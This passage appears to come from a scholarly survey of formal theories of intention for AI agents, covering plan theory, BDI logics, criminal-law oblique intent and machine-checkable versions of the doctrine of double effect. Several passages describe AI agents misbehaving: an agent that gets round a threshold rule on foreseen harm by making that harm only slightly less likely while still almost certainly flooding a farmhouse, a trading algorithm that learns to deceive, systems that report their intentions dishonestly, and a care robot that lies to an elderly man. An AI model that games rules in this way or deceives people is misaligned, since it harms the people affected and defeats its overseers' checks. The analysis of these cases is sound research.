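The counterfactual definition and Bratman's account also give different answers for a video game that Bratman describes. A player shoots at two targets, knowing that she can hit either but not both. Suppose that she has a 0.4 chance of hitting each, a hit gains 10 and playing loses 1, so playing is worth 7. If the result for one target were guaranteed without her playing, not playing would be worth 4. If both results were guaranteed, it would be worth 8. Not playing is therefore better only when both results are guaranteed, so the counterfactual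 definition implies that she intends to hit each target. For Bratman this would be incoherent, because a rational person's plans must be consistent with each other and with her beliefs. He suggests that she intends only to hit one or the other.

The same demand changes the verdict on the marksman who fires to give the prisoner a 0.01 chance of living. The marksman is confident that the prisoner will die, so Bratman would probably say that the marksman intends only to try to save him. The student who studies for good grades and a job is an easier case for the plan theory. If she gets the grades but not the job, she will apply for another job, so she intends both, and the theory doesn't need an added variable for her sense of accomplishment.

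It is less clear that the flood-gate agent has commitments at all, since it persists only because persisting has the highest expected utility. Suppose a neighbour offers help while the agent is opening the channel, and the cost of closing the gates falls from 12 to 8. An agent that constantly recalculates would switch at once, while one with a stable plan might not reconsider. The recalculating agent passes Bratman's tests for the village, but it may resemble his cat more than his traveller.

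### Persistent goals

*Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) turns much of this into a logic that defines intention in terms of belief and choice. A possible world in this logic is a complete course of events. An agent believes a statement if the statement is true in every world the agent considers possible. The agent chooses a statement if the statement is true in every world the agent is aiming at. The worlds it aims at must be among those it considers possible.

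Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate the central definition. An agent has a persistent goal p if

- it chooses that p will be true later,
- it believes that p is not true now, and
- it will not give up this choice before it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.

An agent intends an action when it has a persistent goal of having done the action right after believing it was about to do it. Intending an outcome requires a similar condition on what the agent expected, so accidents such as Louis running over his uncle don't count as intended.

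Persistent goals pass the tracking test almost by definition. An agent that fails but believes that success is still possible keeps the goal and is disposed to try again. The filter on conflicting plans also follows, because an agent that intends to do b and believes that doing a would prevent b forever cannot intend to do a and then b. To show that an intention makes the agent look for a way to carry it out, Creel and colleagues must also assume that agents do not procrastinate forever.

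They add this assumption because of an objection by the computer scientist Munindar Singh. In the original theory, if an agent is always right about whether its goal has come true, and never comes to believe it impossible, the goal must eventually come true, even if the agent does nothing. Singh also showed that, under the theory, an agent cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. After turning a crank, the agent believes it has done so, and it cannot have a persistent goal that it believes it has already achieved. Creel and colleagues solve this by tying each action to an expected result, so a lumberjack can intend every chop because each is meant to make a deeper cut.

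### The dental patient's pain

Logics of belief usually assume that an agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs. If intention worked the same way, an agent would intend every known consequence of what it intends. A patient who intends to have a tooth filled and knows that it will hurt would then intend the pain. Logicians call this the problem of side effects.

Cohen and Levesque's logic avoids the general rule because the patient may stop expecting the consequence. If she learns about anaesthetics, she can stop choosing futures that contain pain and still choose the filling, so the pain was not a persistent goal. Creel and colleagues concede that the logic gives this answer "for the wrong reasons". If the patient keeps expecting pain until the dentist has finished, both the pain and the filling meet the definition.

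The flood-gate agent shows that, oddly, whether an expected side effect counts as a persistent goal can depend on luck. Suppose the agent is certain that diverting the water will flood the farmhouse. The house then floods in every world the agent is aiming at, so the agent chooses the flood in Cohen and Levesque's sense. Their condition on giving up the choice concerns what actually happens. If the house floods as expected, the agent keeps the choice until it believes that the flood has happened, so the flood was a persistent goal. If the water unexpectedly drains away and the agent decides not to send more, the flood was not a persistent goal, even though the agent's state of mind when it acted was the same. The result of Bratman's test depends instead on what the agent *would* do if the house stayed dry, whether or not it actually does.

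Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, instead treat intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and desire, in what is known as a belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. Each world is now a tree whose branches are the agent's options, and the agent intends whatever is true in all its intention worlds. Every world the patient believes possible must have a matching intention world, but she may also have intention worlds that match nothing she believes possible. If the filling is painless in one of these, she does not intend the pain, however firmly she expects it.

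This blocks the unwanted conclusion but does not explain why it fails. The logic allows the patient not to intend the pain but does not require this, and the modeller decides whether to include the painless world. Intentions are still closed under logical implication, so an agent that intends the village to stay dry must also intend that "the village stays dry or the farmhouse floods".

Treating intention as basic does let Rao and Georgeff compare different kinds of commitment:

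- A blindly committed agent keeps trying to save the village until it believes that it has succeeded.
- A single-minded agent also stops if it believes that success is no longer possible, for example because the banks have burst.
- An open-minded agent stops if saving the village is no longer one of its goals, for example because everyone has moved away.

### Intentions as answers to a question

The philosophers Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein proposed a more principled repair in 2023. They treat an intention as an answer to the question "what to do?", so an agent intends only the consequences that bear on its question. In *Hyperintensional Intention*, Khaitovich and Özgün (2025) set out this theory and argue that it still counts too many consequences as intended.

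The theory represents a decision problem by dividing the possible worlds into groups, one for each complete solution. Someone going to the railway station might consider the bus, the tram and walking. If the bus and tram leave from the same stop, they may settle for "bus or tram", which is a partial solution. An agent intends a statement if the statement is true in every world that fulfils the agent's intention, and if any solution to the problem settles whether the statement is true.

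Suppose the patient's problem is whether to have the tooth filled. Deciding against it would not settle whether she will be in pain, since the tooth may ache anyway. Pain is therefore not part of her problem, and she does not intend it.

The repair fails if a side effect occurs exactly when the agent takes a particular option. In Khaitovich and Özgün's example, a citizen pays her taxes to stay out of trouble, knowing that the monarch always spends the money on ceremonies. "Her taxes are paid" and "her paid taxes go on ceremonies" are true in the same worlds, so if each is a basic statement in the logic, she cannot intend one without intending the other. Likewise, if diverted water is certain to reach the farmhouse, the house floods exactly when the flood-gate agent diverts the water, so the theory implies that the agent intends the flood. The theory does not imply this if the water has a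 0.9 probability of reaching the farmhouse.

In another of their examples, a clerk has a pile of 48 railway tickets, one for each hourly train from each of two platforms. A customer asks for train (2;13). The clerk knows that this train leaves from platform 2 at 13:00, but looks only for the number. Dividing the worlds by train number gives the same groups as dividing them by platform and time, so the theory implies that the clerk also intends the customer to leave from platform 2. Bratman's tracking test supports the objection, because if the railway moved the train to the other platform, the clerk would still hand over the ticket with the right number.

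Khaitovich and Özgün conclude that a logic of intention must be *hyperintensional*, meaning it can distinguish statements that are true in exactly the same worlds. The table illustrates the four closure rules they drop and the three principles they keep.

| Rule | Status | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An agent intends whatever its intention logically implies | Dropped | Intending a dry village does not require intending "a dry village or a flooded farmhouse" |
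| An agent intends whatever it knows must follow | Dropped | The patient intends the filling but not the pain |
| An agent intends anything logically equivalent | Dropped | Intending a dry village does not require intending "a dry village, and a farmhouse that either floods or does not" |
| An agent intends anything it knows to be equivalent | Dropped | The citizen intends to pay her taxes but not to fund ceremonies |
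| Intentions are consistent | Kept | A traveller who intends to fly on Sunday does not intend not to |
| Separate intentions combine | Kept | A traveller who intends to meet a friend and intends to fly home intends to do both |
| An agent intends a known consequence if it also partly solves the agent's problem | Kept | If the clerk also had to choose a platform, the clerk would intend platform 2 |

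The rule that an agent who intends two things also intends both together is contentious, because it seems to imply that every agent has a single intention made up of all its others. Khaitovich and Özgün adopt the rule and leave a fuller defence for later.

Each model in Khaitovich and Özgün's logic contains a set of problems, which are no longer identified with divisions of worlds. The model also specifies which problems each basic statement helps to solve. An agent intends a statement if the statement helps to solve the agent's current problem and is true in every world that fulfils the agent's intention. "Her taxes are paid" can help to solve the citizen's problem while "her paid taxes go on ceremonies" does not. Khaitovich and Özgün prove that a short list of axioms yields exactly the statements that hold in all such models.

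The logic does not determine which statements belong to which problem. Khaitovich and Özgün appeal to control, leaving the ceremonies out of the citizen's problem because she cannot stop the monarch from spending her taxes on them. But she could refuse to pay, and the patient could refuse the filling. The flood-gate agent has even more control, because it could keep both the village and the farmhouse dry by closing the gates. It also considered the loss of the farmhouse when choosing, which suggests that the farmhouse was part of its problem. If so, and if the farmhouse is certain to flood, the last rule in the table implies that the agent intends the flooding. A modeller can avoid this by declaring the farmhouse outside the problem, but needs a reason other than control, such as that the agent would not try again if the house stayed dry.

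### Systems without an explicit plan

The plan theory needs no utilities, so it avoids having to choose a reference set or decide what an impossible world is worth. It also covers the time between a decision and its execution, when an agent may fail, retry or reconsider. In BDI models, however, the agent's intentions are usually part of the input. The logic determines what an agent with those intentions must also believe, want or do, but does little to help a designer find out what a given system intends. Rao and Georgeff (1995) report that decision theorists doubted whether agents need all three attitudes of belief, desire and intention, while others doubted whether three were enough.

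This matters little for programs whose plans can be read directly. According to *Planning Agents*, the first working BDI system was PRS, which Georgeff and Lansky described in 1987. Programs of this type store their goals and plans separately, so an engineer can check whether flooding the farmhouse is a step in a plan. A learned policy may only turn observations into actions, without a separate record of its commitments. An engineer can still make an outcome fail and see whether the system tries again, but a system may give up on something it intended because a second attempt would take too much effort. *Towards Responsible AI* proposes numerical measures of intentional behaviour for agents that act under uncertainty.

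Some philosophers deny that an intention is a separate mental state. On a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) traces to Elizabeth Anscombe and Michael Thompson, someone who intends to visit the zoo next Thursday is already on the way to doing so, even if they have taken no visible step. This view would suit a machine that has no stored plan, because its intention would lie in the course of action under way. But a person who intends to walk home by the shortest route may take a wrong turn, and is then no longer doing so. To see that the turn was a mistake, an observer has to know which route the person meant to take, and the same is true of a flood controller that opens the wrong channel.

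## Near-certain side effects as a second kind of intent

An aircraft owner puts a bomb on one of their own planes to collect the insurance. The owner does not want the passengers dead, but knows that they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes. Ashton takes this example from a 2015 report by the Law Commission and shows that, under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, the owner does not intend the deaths.

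Suppose the payout is worth 100 to the owner, going shopping is worth 1, and the deaths are worth −20, so bombing the plane is worth 80. If the payout were certain anyway, shopping would be worth 101 and the owner would choose it, so the owner intends the payout. If the explosion were certain anyway, shopping would be worth 81, so the owner also intends the explosion, as a means. If only the deaths were certain anyway, shopping would be worth −19 and the owner would still plant the bomb, so the owner does not intend the deaths. Bratman's tests give the same result, since an owner who learned that the passengers had survived would not try to kill them.

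Criminal law recognises oblique intent, in which a person brings about an outcome they did not aim at but knew to be almost certain. It does so because few people would accept the lack of an aim to kill as a defence to murder in such a case.

### Purpose and foresight in criminal law

English courts have been reluctant to define even direct intent. In 1985 Lord Bridge advised judges to leave the meaning of "intent" to the jury's good sense. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, pieces together the usual understanding from cases and textbooks. On this understanding, a person directly intends what they aim at, even if they don't find it desirable or, like the distant shooter, will probably fail.

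Direct intent also covers the means to an end. In a 1960 case, a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption. The court held that he intended to corrupt a public official, which was a crime, even though his ultimate aim was the opposite.

The leading English decision on side effects is the House of Lords' *R v Woollin* (1998). Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to cause serious injury. The trial judge told the jury they could find intention if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him of murder. The House of Lords reduced the conviction to manslaughter because the judge's phrase had blurred the distinction between intention and recklessness.

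The Lords approved a stricter direction. Where a defendant might not have desired the result, the jury may not find the intention needed for murder unless they are sure that death or serious injury was a "virtual certainty (barring some unforeseen intervention)" and that the defendant appreciated this. Read literally, the direction only specifies when a jury may *not* find intention. Lord Steyn went further in his explanation: "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result."

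American law uses different labels. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a template first adopted in 1962, influenced the criminal codes of thirty-four states. Under the Code, a person acts *purposely* if causing the result is their "conscious object", and *knowingly* if they are aware that their conduct is "practically certain" to cause it. "Intentionally" means purposely, so the aircraft owner kills the passengers knowingly but not intentionally. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2*, by contrast, groups intent with knowledge, defines both by practical certainty, and reserves "purpose" for results that a person consciously desires.

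The label matters when an offence can be committed only with intention. In England and Wales, a person who means to cause serious injury and kills someone is currently guilty of murder. In a consultation that closed in September 2026, the Law Commission provisionally proposed an offence of first-degree murder for unlawful killing with the intention to kill. The aircraft owner would be guilty of that offence only if "intention" included foresight of near-certain death.

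### Ashton's definitions

Ashton wants definitions that a court might recognise, because a programmer who relies on a psychological or ethical theory of intention may find that judges use another one. Ashton derives twelve requirements from the law:

- The agent is aware of the result, or could be.
- It could have acted otherwise.
- It acts, and does not merely wish or plan.
- Its action can affect the result, so a football spectator cannot intend a win.
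- It foresees that the action can cause the result.
- A directly intended result need only be foreseeable, not likely.
- An agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means.
- An agent can obliquely intend a side effect.
- An agent intends a future result only if it is committed to the action that would cause it.
- The agent's own estimates of causes and probabilities count.
- The relevant intention is the one the agent had when it acted.
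- Intention does not depend on success.

The last three requirements explain why Ashton concludes that an owner who buys a fake bomb from undercover police, believing it can explode, has the same intentions as if it were real. This matches the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, under which a person can be guilty of attempting an impossible crime.

Ashton then defines three kinds of intent:

- An agent *directly intends* a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, and foresaw that its action could cause it. In addition, it must either have aimed at the result or have had an alternative that it thought less likely to cause it.
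- An agent has *means-end intent*, which counts as direct, for a result that its action causes and that is necessary for something else it directly intends.
- An agent *obliquely intends* a result if it intends some other result and is almost certain either that its action will also cause this one, or that this one will follow if its plan succeeds.

A dental patient who expects a filling to hurt therefore obliquely intends the pain. The logics of planning were deliberately designed to avoid that conclusion. Ashton accepts it, because in law a person can intend something without wanting it.

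An agent has *ulterior intent* if it is already committed to an action in some foreseeable future situation and would intend the result in that situation. Ashton suggests that an algorithm deployed with a fixed policy has this kind of commitment, and that deploying it could already amount to an attempted crime. But the 1981 Act requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", so a court would first have to decide that deployment met this requirement.

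### The threshold C

Ashton's companion paper turns oblique intent into a formula that fits Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's causal models. Let a be the agent's action, g an outcome it intends, s a side effect, and C a threshold between 0 and 1. The agent obliquely intends s if either of these conditions holds:

- the act clause: Pr([A = a]s) > C;
- the success clause: Pr([A = a](s and g)) / Pr([A = a]g) > C.

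The act clause uses the probability of the side effect given the action, and the success clause uses its probability given that the action also achieves the agent's goal. The variables in s must differ from those the agent intends to affect.

The success clause covers plans that are unlikely to work. Suppose the owner's bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, and that an explosion would certainly kill everyone and bring the payout. With the utilities above, planting it has an expected utility of 0.015 × 80 = 1.2, which is still better than shopping. The passengers die with probability 0.015, far below any plausible C. But they die in every case where the owner collects, so the probability of their deaths given that the owner collects is 0.015/0.015 = 1. This satisfies the success clause, so the owner obliquely intends the deaths.

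Without the success clause, a bomber could avoid a finding of intent by using unreliable equipment. The *Woollin* direction requires death to be virtually certain as a result of the defendant's actions, so it does not clearly cover a bomb that may well fail. Ashton takes the clause from the Law Commission's draft legislation, which refers to what the defendant knew would happen "if he were to succeed in his purpose".

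The flood-gate agent intends to keep the village dry, and diverting the water is certain to achieve this. The probability for the farmhouse is therefore 0.9 under both clauses, and the verdict depends only on C.

| Side effect | Probability given the act | Probability given success | Obliquely intended at C = 0.95? | Obliquely intended at C = 0.85? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers die, reliable bomb | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
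| Passengers die, 1.5% bomb | 0.015 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Farmhouse floods | 0.9 | 0.9 | No | Yes |

Ashton's verbal definition requires the action to cause the side effect, but the formula as printed includes only the side effect's probability. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example of six people in danger, five die whatever the agent does. Under the formula, an agent that pulls the lever to save the sixth would obliquely intend those five deaths, since their probability is 1. The formula needs a further condition, for example that some alternative would have made the side effect less likely.

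### Who sets the threshold

Ashton leaves C open, and the courts have never given it a number, though they have changed their minds about roughly where it lies. In a 1975 case, a woman had burned down the house of her romantic rival and killed the rival's children. The trial judge told the jury to convict her of murder if she knew that death or serious injury was "highly probable". The House of Lords upheld the conviction by three votes to two, but the three judges in the majority each gave a different test, one of which required only awareness of a serious risk. Later decisions raised the standard to virtual certainty. A flood with a probability of 0.9 would plausibly have met the "highly probable" test, but it is hard to call it virtually certain.

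In 1986 Lord Scarman preferred to tell juries that probability was relevant without naming a level. A designer has to choose a level, because a program needs a number. If the company that sells the system also chooses C, it has an interest in setting it high.

A sharp threshold also gives the agent a reason to keep the probability of harm just below it. Suppose that diverting the water were certain to flood the farmhouse, and that putting out a few sandbags would reduce the probability to 0.94 but lower utility by 1. An agent that only maximised utility would not use them, because they would reduce the expected loss from flooding by only 0.6. An agent forbidden to intend harm obliquely at C = 0.95 would put them out and then divert the water, for an expected utility of −10.4, which is better than the −12 for closing the gates by hand. It would comply with the rule and still almost certainly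 flood the house. With C at 0.85, it would have to close the gates. The success clause prevents the agent from evading the rule by making its whole plan less reliable, but not from evading it by making the harm itself slightly less likely.

Courts face this problem in a milder form. Lord Steyn conceded that a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team might escape a murder conviction, because that death was not virtually certain. He thought this acceptable because the terrorist would still be guilty of manslaughter, for which a judge can impose a life sentence. A planner that checks only for oblique intent has no lesser category, so its designer would need a separate rule for reckless harm.

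C can also miss side effects that become nearly certain through repetition. If an agent makes 300 independent diversions, each with a 0.02 chance of flooding a house, the probability that at least one house floods is 1 − 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.998. The policy as a whole exceeds the threshold even though no single decision comes near it. Applying C to whole policies would fix this, but it would have a serious drawback, since anyone who opened a long enough motorway would then obliquely intend a fatal accident.

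### The implicit-aim clause

A more serious problem with Ashton's definition of direct intent is that an agent can meet the last condition without aiming at the result, merely because it had a less risky alternative. Ashton calls this "implicit aim".

The flood-gate agent meets this condition for the farmhouse because it foresaw the flood and both of its alternatives would have kept the house dry. It therefore directly intends the flood, whatever the value of C, and would do so even if diverting had only a 0.01 chance of flooding the house. The aircraft owner likewise directly intends the passengers' deaths, because going shopping would not have killed anyone. That contradicts the companion paper, which introduces oblique intent because the owner does not directly intend them. If the clause stands, almost every foreseen side effect that the agent could have made less likely becomes directly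 intended, which leaves few that are only obliquely intended.

Ashton asks whether the clause is too strong and answers that it reflects what courts do. Suppose someone of sound mind aims a gun they know to be loaded at another person's head and fires. No court would take seriously a claim that they meant no harm. Judges and juries cannot observe a defendant's mental state directly, so they treat the choice to shoot, when harmless actions were available, as evidence of what the defendant intended. Gervais and Nay (2026) give this argument some support in *The Phantom Agent*, where they hold that legal intent has never been a simple report on a person's inner state and that courts routinely infer or impute it.

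The gun example is persuasive because hardly any other purpose would explain the shot, whereas diverting a river has an obvious other purpose. *Woollin* also counts against the clause. Woollin could have put his son down safely and must have known that this was less likely to hurt the child, so under the clause he directly intended the injury. But the House of Lords held that awareness of a substantial risk was not enough even for the wider kind of intention. Courts do infer aims from actions, but they consider all the evidence, some of which can defeat the inference.

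Ashton's argument is weaker still for machines. A main theme of the same paper is that investigators can examine an algorithm's workings in a way they cannot examine a person's mind. When they can, they have less need to presume an aim. Ashton also notes that the clause resembles Beckers's belief condition for moral responsibility, and it seems to fit better there than in a definition of intent. The flood-gate agent could have avoided the flood and is answerable for it, but this does not show what it was trying to do.

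### The child in the burning building

The legal scholar J. C. Smith pointed out in 1990 that treating near-certainty alone as intent can lead to condemning the wrong people. For example, a father throws his child from a burning house because the child will otherwise die in the fire, knowing that the fall will cause grave injuries. Smith proposed an exception, under which a person whose purpose is to avoid a result cannot obliquely intend it.

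Suppose the child will die with probability 0.97 if thrown and with probability 1 if left inside. At C = 0.95, the act clause alone would imply that the father obliquely intends the death. But he throws the child to give it a 0.03 chance of survival, so whether the child lives is a variable he intends to affect. Ashton's formula excludes such variables from the side effects, and so includes Smith's exception. The implicit-aim clause also gives the right answer, because the father had no alternative that made the child's death less likely.

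A broken leg is a harder case. The father knows that the fall will almost certainly break the leg and that the fire would not. If the broken leg has its own variable in the model, he therefore obliquely intends the injury, and by the implicit-aim clause he also intends it directly. Smith's exception avoids this result only if we describe the broken leg and the death as the same outcome, "serious harm", which the father was trying to reduce.

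### Harm that machines cause as a side effect

Ashton nevertheless regards oblique intent as the more important kind for algorithms, because few developers will build a system to commit a crime. A single-minded system that lacks common sense is more likely to do harm while pursuing a legitimate goal. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the flood-gate agent does not intend the flood, so a ban that covered only intended harm would not stop it from diverting the water.

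AI safety researchers work on preventing such "side effects". In *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs*, Ashton (2022) objects that they use the term loosely and that calling a harm a side effect implies less responsibility for it.

Oblique intent may also be easier to establish. To apply the act clause, a court or a planning program needs to know the probability of the harm and that the agent intended something else, but it does not need to know what else the agent intended. This is useful when a system has learned its behaviour and nobody can state its goals precisely. The success clause has less of this advantage, because calculating the probability of harm given success requires knowing what would count as success. Both clauses also require forecasts, and Ashton notes that some learning systems choose actions without explicitly predicting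 their results.

The claim that most harm will come from side effects is a prediction, and Ashton offers no count of incidents to support it. Machines can also use harm as a means to a goal. Ashton thinks a trading algorithm could plausibly learn to deceive others because deception is profitable, in which case it would directly intend to mislead them. A designer therefore has reason to check for both kinds of intent.

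But a machine that refused to cause any harm it foresaw as nearly certain would be of little use in surgery. A surgeon who performs a drastic lifesaving operation knows that it will badly injure the patient. Ashton leaves open whether the surgeon intends this harm directly, as a means, or only obliquely. In either case the surgeon is not culpable, and Ashton explains this by the doctrine of double effect or the legal defence of necessity rather than the theory of intent.

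## The doctrine of double effect as a rule for an agent's choices

The doctrine of double effect is one possible excuse for the surgeon. Several computer scientists have written its conditions in a form that a program can check.

### A logic of events and attitudes

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) states the doctrine in a logic called the deontic cognitive event calculus. The core of this logic describes facts that change over time, such as "the trolley is on track 1", and how actions start or end them. The logic adds operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends and ought to do. For example, K(a, t, φ) means that agent a knows φ at time t.

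Ordinary logic can lead to false conclusions about such attitudes. Suppose a detective knows that the killer is the owner of the knife. Moe owns the knife, but the detective does not know that Moe is the killer. Ordinary logic allows "the owner of the knife" to be replaced with "Moe" in any statement, which wrongly implies that the detective knows Moe is the killer. The calculus does not allow this substitution inside statements about what somebody knows or intends.

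This logic defines intention by rules of proof, whereas Rao and Georgeff's uses possible worlds. Under one rule, an agent intends to do something if it believes it is in a certain situation and correctly believes it ought to do that thing there, so its intentions can follow from its duties.

### The clauses of the doctrine

In the table, Γ is the set of statements that describe the agent and its world. Good effects have positive utility and bad effects have negative utility.

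| Clause | What the program checks |
|---|---|
| No rule forbids the action | Γ does not imply that the agent ought to refrain |
| The action does enough good | Its net utility up to a time limit H exceeds a positive threshold γ |
| The agent intends a good effect | Γ implies that the agent intends at least one good effect, and the action does enough good even if one ignores all the others |
| The agent intends no bad effect | Γ does not imply that the agent intends any bad effect |
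| No bad effect is a means to a good one | Γ implies this for every bad effect and every good effect up to H |
| The agent would rather be in a different situation | Nothing, since the paper leaves this clause for later work |

The action's net utility is the utility of the facts it starts minus the utility of the facts it ends, summed over every moment after the action until H.

The clauses on prohibitions and bad intentions hold whenever Γ does not imply that such a prohibition or intention exists. An agent with a bad intention therefore satisfies the clauses on intentions if nobody has recorded that intention in Γ.

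To decide whether a bad effect is a means, one deletes from Γ every statement that mentions a person or thing involved in that effect. If the remaining statements imply that the later good effect does not happen, the bad effect is a means. This closely resembles Thomson's test, in which one imagines that the person on the side track had vanished.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord applied the clauses to the plain trolley case, with a switch instead of the lever, and to the footbridge case. In both, two people are in danger instead of five, and saving them kills a third person. Each death has a utility of −1, γ is 0.5, and the agent has a duty to save the two.

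Both actions leave one person dead instead of two, a gain of 1, and both passed the clauses on prohibitions and intentions. After the program deleted every statement about the third person, switching still saved the two, but there was nobody to push. The program therefore permitted switching and rejected pushing. The proofs took just over a second in total, not counting the time to simulate each case.

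The simulations compare outcomes with and without the action, but the printed formula for net utility does not. Taken literally, the formula would count only the third person's death and rule out both actions, because saving someone prevents a death but does not end one.

The test for means also has a weakness, because it deletes things rather than events. If the flood-gate agent's designer recorded the bad effect as "the channel floods the farmhouse", the test would also delete the channel. The agent could then no longer divert the river, and the flood would count as a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe their definition as a first cut.

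### Triple effect and other variants

The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect for cases like the loop, where many people accept turning the trolley even though it will stop only by hitting someone. She argues that an agent can act *because* an effect will occur without acting *in order to* produce it. Suppose someone wants to give a party but would not do so if he had to clean up alone. He expects his guests to feel indebted and help. He gives the party because they will feel indebted, but his aim is to have fun. In the same way, the bystander turns the trolley to get it away from the five, and is willing to do so because the person on the loop will stop it from coming round again.

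In the formal version, triple effect drops the clause on means and keeps the one on bad intentions. It therefore forbids less than double effect, although Govindarajulu and Bringsjord list it among "increasingly stronger" versions of the doctrine. In their own footbridge case, pushing failed only the clause on means, so without that clause the program would wrongly allow it. Kamm's distinction needs a finer account of intention than one that derives the agent's aims from its duty to save two people.

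*Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* describes an earlier logic program that also models double and triple effect. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia had also tested a program for double effect on trolley cases.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also suggest strengthening the doctrine by extending the time limit H. This makes the clauses on means and intentions stricter, since there are more effects to check. But it can make the requirement for enough good easier to meet, because a gain of 1 at every moment eventually adds up to more than any γ.

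A second paper, *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017), added the missing clause on wanting a different situation. The clause requires the agent to wish to be in a situation that offers an innocent action with no bad effects, and to believe that it would not perform the present action there. The program took 0.8 seconds to derive the wish and 8.4 seconds to derive the belief.

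The program proves a statement of the form "if φ were true, ψ would be true" by finding some part of Γ that is consistent with φ and that implies ψ once φ is added. This standard is too easy to meet. Suppose Γ contains two statements: all humans are mortal, and Socrates is human. The program can use the first statement alone to prove that if Socrates were not mortal, he would not be human. It can also use the second alone to prove that he would still be human. So even if the program proves that an agent would act differently in another situation, it might also be able to prove that the agent would act the same.

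Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say this clause means that the action is unavoidable, but the formal version does not require it to be. The flood-gate agent may well wish that the river were not rising, and it would leave the channel alone on a dry day, but it could still have spared the farmhouse by closing the gates by hand.

### Building a compliant agent and checking an existing one

A designer can use the clauses to build an agent that rejects any action that fails them, or to check a system that somebody else built. For such a check, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require access to the system's intentions and the prohibitions it recognises. They consider it impossible to verify a system that reveals only its inputs and outputs, and note that a system's statements about its intentions may be dishonest.

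Their example has two driving systems with the same utilities and options. Each must hit either a person or a dog, and each hits the dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and does so whenever it can. Under the formal doctrine, that system's action is impermissible and the other's is permissible.

A classical planner is easier to check because its goal is explicit. A plan is a sequence of actions, each with preconditions that must hold before it and effects that hold after it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest counting one effect as a means to another if some action in the plan requires the first effect and a later action produces the second. This definition is too broad. If a robot breaks a vase, sweeps up the pieces and then makes coffee, the broken vase counts as a means to the coffee, because sweeping requires the broken vase and comes before making the coffee.

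### Double effect in HERA

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes HERA, a software library that evaluates an action by several moral principles, including double effect. HERA uses causal models in which every variable is true or false, and the modeller lists what the agent intends by each action. To test whether a harm is a means to the good consequence, the program sets the harm to false by intervention and checks whether the good consequence disappears.

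In one example, a care robot tells an elderly man that it will be sent to the junkyard unless he exercises. This is a lie, but he believes it, exercises and becomes healthy. His health has a value of 5 and his false belief a value of −1. If the model is changed so that he does not hold the false belief, he no longer exercises. The belief is therefore a means to his health, and the doctrine does not permit the robot to lie.

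HERA permits the crew of an overloaded boat to throw the heaviest passenger into the sea to save three others. Lindner and colleagues explain that, under the but-for test, throwing him out does not cause his death, because he would also drown if the boat sank. But HERA would permit the throw even if he alone could have swum to shore. In their model, the throw keeps the boat afloat whether or not he dies, so his death is not a means of saving the others.

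HERA can represent uncertainty about values, but not about effects. Suppose a robot does not know whether people value cakes or whether they value deaths, and gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25. After it sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death, its confidence that double effect permits baking rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and its confidence that it permits killing falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

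### Judging a whole plan

A harm may come from one action and serve a goal that only a later action achieves. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, therefore apply the doctrine to complete plans. A plan passes if

- none of its actions is bad in itself,
- at least one of its goals is good and none is bad,
- no harm in the final state is a means to a goal, and
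- the total utility of the final state is above zero.

A harm is a means if removing it from the effects of one or more of the plan's actions would stop the plan from reaching one of its goals. If the removal leaves a later action's preconditions unmet, the plan continues without that action.

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel use two examples to show why one must try different sets of actions. If a plan lights a room with both a lamp and a candle, an object in the room stays visible until one deletes the light from both actions. But if a plan presses a toggle switch twice, deleting both presses leaves the lamp in the same final state, while deleting only one changes it.

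Pulling the lever in the plain trolley case satisfies all the conditions. Pushing the man off the footbridge fails two of them, because pushing counts as bad in itself in the model and because the plan works only if the man's body is on the track. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) builds on this approach to explain which facts make a plan impermissible.

The rule covers only harms that remain at the end of a plan. An agent could therefore lock someone in a room as a means to its goal, release them afterwards, and still satisfy the rule. To prevent this, a modeller can add a permanent fact that records the harm.

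The flood-gate agent needs two adjustments before the rule can be applied. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so suppose that diverted water is certain to reach the farmhouse. It also requires good outcomes with positive utility, but none of the agent's utilities is positive. Let a dry village be worth 25 and a flooded one −25, which keeps the difference of 50. Diverting the water then has a total of 25 − 10 = 15. Deleting the flooded farmhouse leaves the village dry, so the farmhouse flood is a side effect and diverting passes. Closing the gates by hand also passes, with a total of 13.

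Now suppose that the side channel curves back towards the village, and that the water would flood the village unless the farmhouse and its yard held it. The utilities are the same, but if the flooding of the farmhouse is deleted, the village now floods. Flooding the farmhouse is therefore a means of saving the village, so the agent may not divert the water.

### Deleting an outcome and guaranteeing it

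Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test for intention also changes an outcome artificially, but they guarantee the outcome instead of deleting it, and check whether some alternative then becomes as good as the agent's choice. Their test identifies outcomes that would make the plan pointless if they were guaranteed, while deletion identifies harms that the plan needs.

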